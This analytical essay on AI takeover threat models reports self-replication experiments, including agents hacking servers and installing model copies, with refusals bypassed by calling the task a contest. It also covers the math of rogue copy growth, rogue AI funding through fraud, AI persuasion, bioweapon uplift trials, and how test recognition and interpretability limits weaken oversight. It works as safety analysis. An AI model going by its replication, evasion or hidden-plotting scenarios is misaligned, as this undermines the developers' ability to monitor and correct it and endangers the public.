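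RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, separately measures many of the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto machines without permission. These skills include passing the identity checks that financial services require, buying computing time from a cloud provider and keeping access to a machine. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying installed.

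An AI system can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete them all in a row. If it succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time, it will complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's tasks are also simpler than the real ones. In its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

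In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 32 AI systems the login details for another machine, so it didn't have to break in, and told it to replicate itself there. The system had to copy its files, install missing software and start a copy that answered messages. Eleven systems managed this at least once in ten attempts, and the best two succeeded seven times. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Some of the other 21 systems may have failed by chance, since a system that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

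These systems had their own weights on the machine they started from. Closed models such as Claude run on a company's servers, and an agent that uses one normally cannot read its weights. A closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, which is why limits on outgoing data matter.

### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to the copying task (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told agents to break into a server, find its login details and install a working model there. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

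| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude results therefore show that these models can install a model on a hacked server, not that Claude can escape from Anthropic.

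Breaking into a server was often easier than getting the copy to work. Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but rarely got the copy working. Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually got it working. Qwen3.6-27B had only 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. Including the 11 further runs it refused lowers its measured rate to 27%. Refusals were an unreliable barrier because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

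The researchers also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The model spread to all three servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, before the researchers stopped it.

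One successful chain proves that repetition is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work. In separate tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of attempts succeeded on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With only one attempt per server, the model would complete all three in about 1 of every 1,000 runs.

The researchers made the task much easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences such as a firewall or an alarm for intruders. The login details were also stored where the flaw exposed them, which is rare on real websites. They gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had suitable chips. The weak defences matter less now that newer models have broken into much harder networks. But an agent on the open internet would still have to find a vulnerable machine that can run it, which Air and colleagues consider the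 likely main bottleneck.

### How fast copies could multiply

The chain took about 54 minutes per machine. If only the newest copy attacked, as in the experiment, the chain would occupy about 27 machines after a day. If every copy kept attacking, growth would be exponential. When a share *q* of the copies each add one more in every round, a single copy becomes

(1 + *q*)^*n*

copies after *n* rounds, and a day has almost 27 rounds.

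| Share of copies that succeed each round | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,000 | 120 million |
| 33% | 47 | 2,250 |
| 6% | 2 | 5 |

A low success rate delays this growth but does not prevent it. At 6%, the population would still reach about six million after ten days. These figures hold only if nobody removes a copy and suitable targets never run out, and neither condition is true.

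Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, add removals to the calculation. If successful copies add *κ* new ones each on average, and defenders remove a share *μ* of all copies in each round, the population *N* changes per round by about

*N* × (*κq* − *μ*).

The number of copies grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If each success adds one copy and a third of attempts succeed, a copy has to survive for three rounds on average to replace itself. Three rounds take 2 hours and 41 minutes, which is how long the chain took. At a success rate of 6%, a copy has to survive for about 15 hours on average.

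Defenders usually take longer than that. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. They add that replicating agents would be hard to recognise because their copies used different transfer methods and settings, and moving large models between servers is routine in AI work. Owners might notice an intruder on AI chips sooner, since the chips are expensive and a hijacked one does less of the owner's work. But if detection did take around ten days, the number of copies would grow whenever a copy could find and take over another suitable machine in less time.

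Cooperation could make large populations more dangerous than small ones. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, *N* agents work together on one attack, and doubling *N* multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−*β*), where *β* measures how much the agents gain from working together. In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With *β* = 0.035, a population of more than about 463 equally capable agents would succeed often enough to grow, so the laboratory's test would be falsely reassuring.

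The threshold depends heavily on *β*, which nobody has measured for this task. It would be about 86 agents if *β* were 0.07 and about 5,800 if *β* were 0.02. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that one successful attack lets every agent in the population add new copies. That might be true if the attack gave access to a whole data centre, but not if it gave access to a single server. They call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near its threshold. They advise developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change, which is sensible whatever the value of *β*.

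### Why the growth would stop

If every attempt succeeded, the copies would occupy more than 500,000 machines after 17 hours. Even with only one chip per machine, that would be more than the about 480,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. Most computers on the internet have no suitable chip. Many that have one are in data centres whose owners can disconnect them, and the copies would have to compete for the rest.

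Moving the weights also takes time. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take 4.4 hours at the faster speed and nine days at the slower one. Some agents in Palisade's experiment saved time by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, but a stolen closed model's weights would not be publicly available unless somebody posted them.

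Fewer machines can run the most capable models. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one data-centre chip, whereas the trillion-parameter model would need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Compressing the weights would reduce this number but might make the model less capable. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, escaped AI systems multiply to about 100,000 by November 2026 and later to about a million. A comment on the scenario suggests that a model near human level at many tasks would be too large to run more than a few million copies. These figures are not measurements, but there is a real trade-off between a model's ability and how many copies can run. Rogue AI systems could reduce this trade-off through distillation or by switching to a better open model, and smaller models are improving quickly.

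### Paying for chips

AI copies that cannot steal enough chips might earn the money to rent or buy them. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs. One source of income it considered was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager to trick a company into sending them money. METR calculated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market.

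Air and colleagues put the rent for the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 per hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. At that price, $100 million would pay for roughly 6,000 to 11,000 chips running day and night for a year. Qwen3.5-122B needs two better chips, which together rent for $5–8 per hour, so the same money would pay for only 1,400 to 2,300 installations.

An AI system has no legal identity to open an account with, but METR thought it could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. The agents could also buy gaming chips in shops. METR estimated that these chips made up about 10% of the computing power available for running AI. To avoid a shutdown, the agents could spread their hardware over many sites. After consulting experts, METR concluded that the agents could probably keep most of these sites hidden if they used known anonymity methods competently.

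Each step is plausible, but the income estimate depends on the agents winning market share against existing competitors. Criminal gangs can run the same open models, and they have people who can collect cash, pass an identity check in person or bribe a bank employee. Banks can also freeze stolen money before the agents spend it. A rogue population might do better by working with a gang, though it would then depend on accomplices with their own interests, as human plotters do.

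### Removing the last copy

Human fugitives can hold out for a long time. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, hid in the Philippine jungle for 29 years after the Second World War and surrendered in 1974, after his former commander relieved him of duty. He was no military threat by then, because he could not multiply or replace his dead companions. An insurgent cell can recruit, but recruiting exposes it to informers, and a new fighter takes years to grow up and at least weeks to train.

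| | Fugitive | Insurgent cell | Rogue AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to keep going | Food and shelter | Food, weapons, money and local support | Chips, power, a network and perhaps money |
| Replaces losses by | Nothing | Recruiting people | Installing the file on another machine |
| Often exposed by | Contacts and supply trips | Informers and intercepted messages | Network traffic, payments and chip use |
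| Ends when | One person dies or gives up | Members are gone and nobody joins | No copy runs and nobody can restart one |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Unlike a person, a stored file needs no food and does not age, so a copy that defenders missed could remain on a disk after they had shut down every running one. The file cannot start itself, but a person or a scheduled program could start it later. If the weights are public, defenders cannot realistically delete every file. They can only stop the running copies and recover the accounts, money and machines those copies controlled.

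Ordinary malicious software can take years to remove. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies took control of the internet addresses it was meant to receive instructions from, yet about 400,000 computers were still infected in 2015. Conficker was a tiny program that ran on almost any Windows machine, so owners could easily overlook it. A large AI model would be easier to find, but it could change its methods when defenders blocked it.

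Defenders would have some advantages that police lack. What they learned from one captured copy would probably apply to many others, and they might be able to use its records to trace the machine that installed it and any machines it had attacked. Survival alone would not give the copies power. A few thousand small models on scattered chips could commit fraud for years without getting closer to controlling an army, unless they found allies or improved faster than the AI systems searching for them.

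### Why developers dropped the threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI used to treat replication as a warning sign that called for stronger safeguards, but neither now uses it as a threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, a model that showed early replication skills would have required the stricter ASL-3 protections. In 2024 the company replaced this with a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. According to wording quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic saw this level as a step towards the real danger, which included systems that could earn money and run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had not explained the downgrade.

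The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research, but not replication. Anthropic rewrote the policy on the general grounds that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors carry on without similar protections, but this applies equally to the dangers the policy still covers. A better argument for dropping replication is that a misaligned model inside an AI company could do more harm by corrupting its successors than by copying itself onto a rented server, and the sabotage threshold directly addresses that corruption.

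OpenAI moved replication from its "tracked" categories, which can delay a release, to its "research" categories. The research categories cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include that the risk be plausible, measurable and severe. Palisade's results weaken any claim that replication cannot be measured, since they give a success rate for every stage. It is less clear whether replication would cause severe harm, because that depends on what the copies could do after spreading. Neither company's policy applies to the Qwen models, the only ones in the experiment that copied themselves.

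## Persuasion, biological weapons and deterrence

Without robots, an AI system copied across scattered machines could not arrest a government. It would have to persuade or frighten people into acting for it. Human plotters have always used both methods, so AI would have a significant advantage only if it were much better at them than people are, or if it could make threats that people could not.

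### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

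The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

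| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Participants who had initially opposed a proposal were also more likely to support it after talking to AI (48%) than after talking to a person (24–34%, depending on the group).

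Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An official who insisted on short messages and took time to check them might therefore remove much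 of AI's advantage.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

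Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This might not matter to a plotter who needed someone's help only once, but one who needed an official's loyalty for years would have to keep persuading the official.

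### Officials with something to lose

Participants in the experiments risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and at most £1 by giving to charity. A general who joins a coup risks prison or death. He can also ask colleagues for advice, whereas the participants heard from only one side. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether AI could persuade officials to act against their own interests.

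The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. This could protect an official whose old friends advise against a plot. But an AI system that had assisted the official for years would also be familiar, and nobody has yet measured the effect of such repeated conversations.

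People have persuaded powerful politicians to act against their own aims. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced segregationist politicians that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Johnson won their trust through long personal acquaintance, and they did not think they were betraying anything. Deceiving officials about whose interests a plan serves may be much easier than persuading them to knowingly commit treason.

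Better persuasion would also help a plotter keep a secret, because fewer people would learn of the plan and refuse to join. Suppose a plotter needs ten officers, and each officer who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting the approach. If one in five agrees, the plotter has to approach about 50 officers, and there is a 1.5% chance that none of the 40 who refuse reports it. If two in five agree, the plotter has to approach only about 25, of whom 15 refuse, and the chance rises to 21%. Doubling the rate of agreement makes secrecy about 14 times as likely, but the plot would still probably leak.

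Shulman told Patel that people strongly resist persuasion and that propaganda has limited power. He expects AI to combine arguments with bribes, secrets from hacked computers and threats against individual leaders. An AI system could also offer to help a country that is behind in AI catch up in return for land, workers and servers. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would take the offer, the same fear that drives arms races.

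### Weapons that depend on knowledge

Shulman argues that an AI system that had just escaped human control would favour weapons that depend mainly on knowledge, because it would have a great deal of intellectual labour and very little equipment. Nuclear weapons need uranium mines and centrifuges, which are expensive and hard to hide. He thinks biological weapons need the least physical equipment, because an infectious disease spreads by itself. In his view, the large Soviet biological weapons programme achieved little because the biology of its day was not good enough.

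A biological weapon that could kill most people would put its owner on the level of a superpower. If AI systems had one, a government that found them misbehaving could no longer simply destroy the data centres. For human plotters, such a weapon has a serious drawback, because it could also kill them, their families and their supporters, whereas AI systems cannot catch a disease.

Someone still has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory, and people learn much of that work by doing it. According to a post published by METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do the work by hand, so the post considered this worth testing.

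*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work needed to produce a virus.

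Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had designed the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In a later analysis pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which makes a modest benefit more likely than none. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

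The models' mistakes may partly explain the disappointing result. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models could fix this problem much sooner than they could give beginners the manual skill they lack. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what beginners could do with today's models.

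The trial made the task easier than it would be in an AI takeover attempt by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a plotter would first have to get. But it also made the task harder, because participants had to know what to ask. An AI system with a plan of its own would tell its helpers what to do, and it might also recruit trained scientists and lie to them about the purpose of the work.

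### How developers rate their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats the more widely available Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

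The higher threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups develop new weapons, but now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give such groups significant help. They might therefore have crossed the old threshold, which makes the current rating less reassuring than it first appears. In an outside review, MCNAIR also points out that the rating relies heavily on labor-intensive tests, which are hard to repeat for every new model.

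In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. More recent tests examine whether models can produce original ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts on pandemics used GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known biology into new threats. The exercise involved only two experts, and they deliberately used simple prompts, as an attacker without special knowledge would. A model seeking a weapon on its own would not be limited by such prompts.

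OpenAI also had an outside firm test how much of a simulated, weeks-long laboratory project Astra could do without guidance. This matters directly for takeover because an AI system that can run an automated laboratory needs fewer human helpers. But Turner quotes OpenAI as having no threshold yet for what result should cause concern. Together, the ratings suggest that no current model could build a superpower's weapon by itself, but the companies that made the ratings also sell the models and express doubts about the ratings.

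### Why mutual destruction restrains people

During the Cold War neither superpower attacked the other, in large part because the survivors would have retaliated. Let *r* be the chance that an attack brings devastating retaliation, *G* the gain if it does not, and *L* the loss if it does. An attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − *r*) × *G* > *r* × *L*.

If a leader thinks losing his life, family and country would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, he should attack only if the risk of retaliation is below about 1%.

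Shulman argues that this threat may have much less effect on AI. Developers create and delete copies of a model all the time during training, so he thinks that the goals a model ends up with are unlikely to depend on the survival of any one copy. The AI systems might accept the loss of almost everything if some copies survived at a remote site with the equipment to rebuild. Let *s* be the chance of that, and *D* the cost of the damage and delay. An attack is then worthwhile if

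(1 − *r*) × *G* + *r* × [*s* × (*G* − *D*) − (1 − *s*) × *L*] > 0.

The table shows the highest risk of retaliation at which an attack would still be worthwhile, with *G* set to 1 and *D* to 0.2. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Chance of surviving with the means to rebuild | Much to lose (*L* = 100) | Little to lose (*L* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (like people) | 1% | 50% |
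| 50% | 2% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | any risk |
| 99% | 83% | any risk |

An AI system with much to lose would not attack just because it had a chance of surviving. Even if it was 90% sure of surviving, it would hold back if the risk of retaliation was above 10%. Its decision would depend just as much on what it expected to happen if it stayed peaceful. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to lose, and Shulman thinks some AI systems might attack early for this reason. People could make an attack less attractive by offering AI systems a future they would not want to lose, provided the systems believed the offer.

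Some people also have little to lose, but they usually need help from others with more to lose. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and transport. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order because Germans would need both after the war. Copies of one model that all cared only about the same goal might have no such reason to disobey.

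AI could also reduce the risk of retaliation. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. Shulman suggests that AI might find these missiles by making better use of sensor data. This would weaken deterrence between human governments too.

Deterrence might still work between AI systems with different goals. Shulman compares them to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one rival to the death may be killed or badly hurt, which benefits the other lions. An AI system that used up its resources in a war with people could likewise leave its rivals in charge.

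### Whether people would give in

Patel suggested that a government facing such a threat should prefer the death of most of its population to losing power to AI for good. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises of good treatment that might be true. If permanent subjection would be as bad as mass death, refusing is better whenever the AI is less likely to carry out its threat than to break its promises. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the AI would break its promises, a government should give in if the chance that it would carry out the threat is 90%, but refuse if that chance is only 10%.

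Leaders might be unsure whether to attack AI systems that threaten them. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes AI systems that build up a base of their own until people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People would know that these systems wanted independence and sometimes behaved badly, but not how dangerous they were. Governments often put off a damaging fight when the danger is uncertain, and each delay would let the base grow.

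### Conquerors and their allies

Patel, who credits the point to Shulman, notes another restraint on human conquerors. Much of the value of a conquered country lies in its people, who grow food, pay taxes and work in mines, so a conqueror who kills them loses much of that value. AI systems with enough robots would not need human workers. History partly supports this distinction. Where European settlers wanted land more than labour, as in much of Australia and North America, they often drove out or killed the inhabitants.

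Conquerors have also needed local allies, and Shulman thinks AI systems could find them in the same way. He cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a comparison he takes from an OpenAI employee. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Their weapons helped them win individual battles, but on their own they would have lost a war against the whole Aztec empire. Peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them, and most of the army that took the capital in 1521 was local. Shulman says the Spaniards subjugated these allies too over time. Patel adds the example of the East India Company, which gained control of India partly by siding with some Indian kingdoms against others.

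Historians have good reasons to doubt that a few well-armed strangers conquered Mexico. Matthew Restall argues that the traditional story greatly exaggerates the role of the Spaniards and neglects their allies, who had aims of their own. The city-state of Tlaxcala was an old enemy of the Aztecs and used the Spaniards against them. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital in 1520 and killed more than half of them, Tlaxcala took in the survivors. It later kept considerable self-government under Spanish rule, so not every ally fared as badly as Shulman suggests. A smallpox epidemic that Cortés had not planned also reached the capital that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor.

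Choosing famous victories also makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. The comparison still supports the more limited claim that a small outside force can win if its opponents are already divided. An AI system would find plenty of rivalries to exploit. But the Spaniards had soldiers who could fight beside Tlaxcala's, while an AI system without bodies could at first offer only advice, money and technology.

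Shulman thinks AI would need fewer allies if it made each one stronger. He points to the initial invasions in the Iraq wars, where American forces with more accurate weapons killed perhaps a hundred opponents for each soldier they lost. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong, armed with old rifles, had outlasted the same army. Shulman replied that American troops worked under legal and moral limits, and that AI could use cameras and phones to watch everyone in a territory it controlled. This answers the objection about holding a country, but not about taking it. A surveillance state also needs forces that can reach the people it identifies, so the AI would still depend on human police or robots.

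### When killing people would also end the AI

AI systems currently depend on people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. If a weapon killed most of these people, the data centres would soon stop. Copies of the AI systems might remain on disks, but nobody would be left to start them. The attack would therefore destroy the AI systems even if nobody retaliated, eliminating the gain *G* in the calculation and any chance of rebuilding.

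AI's dependence on people is the strongest reply to Shulman's argument, and he largely accepts it. He told Patel that the equipment needed to rebuild civilisation would be enormous unless AI first developed much more advanced technology. The dependence also makes an AI's threats less believable. If a government knows that the AI would die with its victims, it has good reason to refuse the AI's demands, provided the AI also knows it would die and wants to survive.

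But the reply doesn't rule out every attack. An AI system might overestimate its ability to manage without people, or have a goal that doesn't require it to survive. It could also threaten a smaller attack that would leave enough workers alive to run the machines. Above all, it could wait until it no longer needs people. In Shulman's scenario, the AI first demands only that people leave it alone while it builds robots and factories that can run without human workers. A government might think that refusing is not worth risking a catastrophe, but if it agreed, the AI would gradually lose the dependence on people that makes mass killing suicidal for it.

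## What makes takeover harder for AI than for people

An AI system that wanted to delay a takeover until it no longer needed people would have to avoid suspicion in the meantime. Human plotters have sometimes managed this for years, but developers can retrain a model, rerun it from an earlier point and inspect its internal calculations. The model also runs on large machines that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off.

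### Training against misconduct

When people see a model misbehave in training, they can adjust its weights to make it less likely to do so again. Shulman told Patel that an AI system would get this kind of negative feedback if people saw it shooting humans. He infers that if AI systems ever do such things openly, people must have already lost control of them. An army that catches a disloyal officer can punish him and frighten the others, but it cannot change every officer's character at once. A developer can come close to doing that with a model, because every copy it runs can use the corrected weights.

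Retraining is also why, as Shulman points out, a plotting AI would have to keep performing well on whatever people check. If it neglected its programming work, its developer would see the poor results and train it further, which might disturb the plan. Past human conspirators, such as the men behind the Gunpowder Plot, could neglect their other work without that risk.

Spies come closest to an exception. Kim Philby joined British intelligence in 1940 while secretly working for Moscow, and did so well that in 1944 he took charge of the section working against the Soviet Union. His colleagues began to suspect him in 1951, but he admitted nothing until January 1963, when he partly confessed and then fled to Moscow. One capable person can evidently pass ordinary checks for a long time. But Philby had to control only his own conduct, whereas any copy's behavior in any task can expose a model.

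If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform did ten tasks a day, together they would do about 110 million a year. A plotting model that gave itself away once in ten million tasks would do so about 11 times a year. Even if reviewers missed nine in ten of these slips, they would have a 69% chance of noticing at least one during the year, and noticing one would cast suspicion on every copy of the model.

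Training can correct only the behavior that people notice and judge accurately. It may also teach a model something narrower than its developer intended, such as avoiding a forbidden act only in situations that resemble the training. Training also runs on software, so it offers no protection if the model has taken over the computers that do the training.

### Restoring and rerunning a model

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the finished model turns out to be hostile, its developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the problem arose, which a government cannot do with a rebellious general.

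Checkpoints also help developers find the cause of misbehaviour. If the last of 1,000 checkpoints misbehaves, a developer can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten rounds are enough to find the first bad checkpoint, because 2^10 is 1,024. The developer can then examine what the model was learning at that time. This method works only if the tests reliably reveal the misbehaviour and it persists once the model has learned it. Investigators who want to know when a human officer became disloyal have to rely on his memory and honesty.

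A company that restores an earlier version of a model to remove a dangerous tendency loses the skills the model learned later, and repeating the same training would probably bring the tendency back. A company that fears its competitors may therefore prefer a quick repair to a restart. If the tendency was there from the first checkpoint, no earlier version is free of it.

A developer can repeatedly return a copy of an AI to the moment before a suspicious act, change one detail, and see whether it does the same thing. The copy has no memory of the earlier runs. A human suspect who is asked the same question many times remembers being asked before, and will probably have worked out what the questioner wants.

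### What 300 tests can miss

A developer that tests a model learns something about every copy that runs from the same weights. Some police forces test their officers by staging a temptation, such as a lost wallet full of cash, but they learn only about the officer tested. It therefore makes sense to test a model far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person.

If bad intent shows in a share *p* of tests, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

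(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 5%. But suppose the model recognises a share *g* of the tests and behaves well in all of those. The chance of missing the bad intent becomes

(1 − *p* × (1 − *g*))^*n*.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, only about 30 of the 300 can reveal the bad intent, and the chance of missing it rises to 74%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 300 tests miss the bad intent | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
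|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 300 |
| 2% | 5% | 305 |
| 20.6% | 9% | 380 |
| 90% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 97% | 30,000 |
| All | 100% | no number is enough |

Researchers have measured a rise from 2% to 20.6% in how often AI models recognize that they are being tested. In this example, the increase almost doubles the chance that the tests miss bad intent, but a developer could offset this with about 75 more tests. Running a model costs so little that even 3,000 tests are affordable. A continued rise in recognition is a bigger worry, because the number of tests needed grows tenfold as recognition goes from 90% to 99%. Measurements can also miss cases in which a model recognizes a test but gives no sign of it, and the reasoning that models write down has become less reliable as evidence.

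The calculation assumes that a model's chance of recognising a test doesn't depend on what the test is about. But the most revealing tests may be the easiest to recognise. If a model would act only when it had a real chance of seizing power, a test would have to convince it that it had one, and such a chance is much harder to fake than a lost wallet. For such a model, *p* might be close to zero in any test that people know how to stage.

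The tests also have to be independent, because testers may learn little more from three hundred versions of the same scene with different names than from one. Still, testers can present the same AI with hundreds of temptations and be sure that it remembers none of the earlier ones, which no intelligence service has ever been able to do with a recruit.

### Looking inside

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating, which are indirect signs of what a person is thinking. A developer can record every number an AI model calculates while producing an answer, although it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

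Some of the internal representations in AI models, the patterns of activity that stand for what a model is processing, are now easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues reported on readable ones in July 2026. If researchers could reliably recognise the patterns that go with deception or a hidden goal, an AI plotting a takeover would have to control its internal states as well as its behaviour.

Detecting a concept inside a model is still a long way from reading a plan. A model summarising a novel about a coup presumably also represents a coup internally, so finding that representation wouldn't show that the model is planning one. Researchers can check their reading of a simple concept against thousands of examples, but nobody has a collection of real takeover plots to check against. They have to deliberately train models to misbehave, and hope that a model that became hostile without such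 training would look similar inside.

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the lies it looks for are rare. Suppose a model lies to further a plot in ten out of a million conversations. If a detector catches 90% of these lies and gives a false alarm in 1% of honest conversations, it will flag nine lies and about 10,000 honest conversations, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 will be correct.

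Investigators screening people would be left with 10,000 suspects, but with a model they can run further checks on every flagged conversation. If two more detectors are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, all three will flag about seven of the ten lies and one honest conversation. If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the extra checks help much less.

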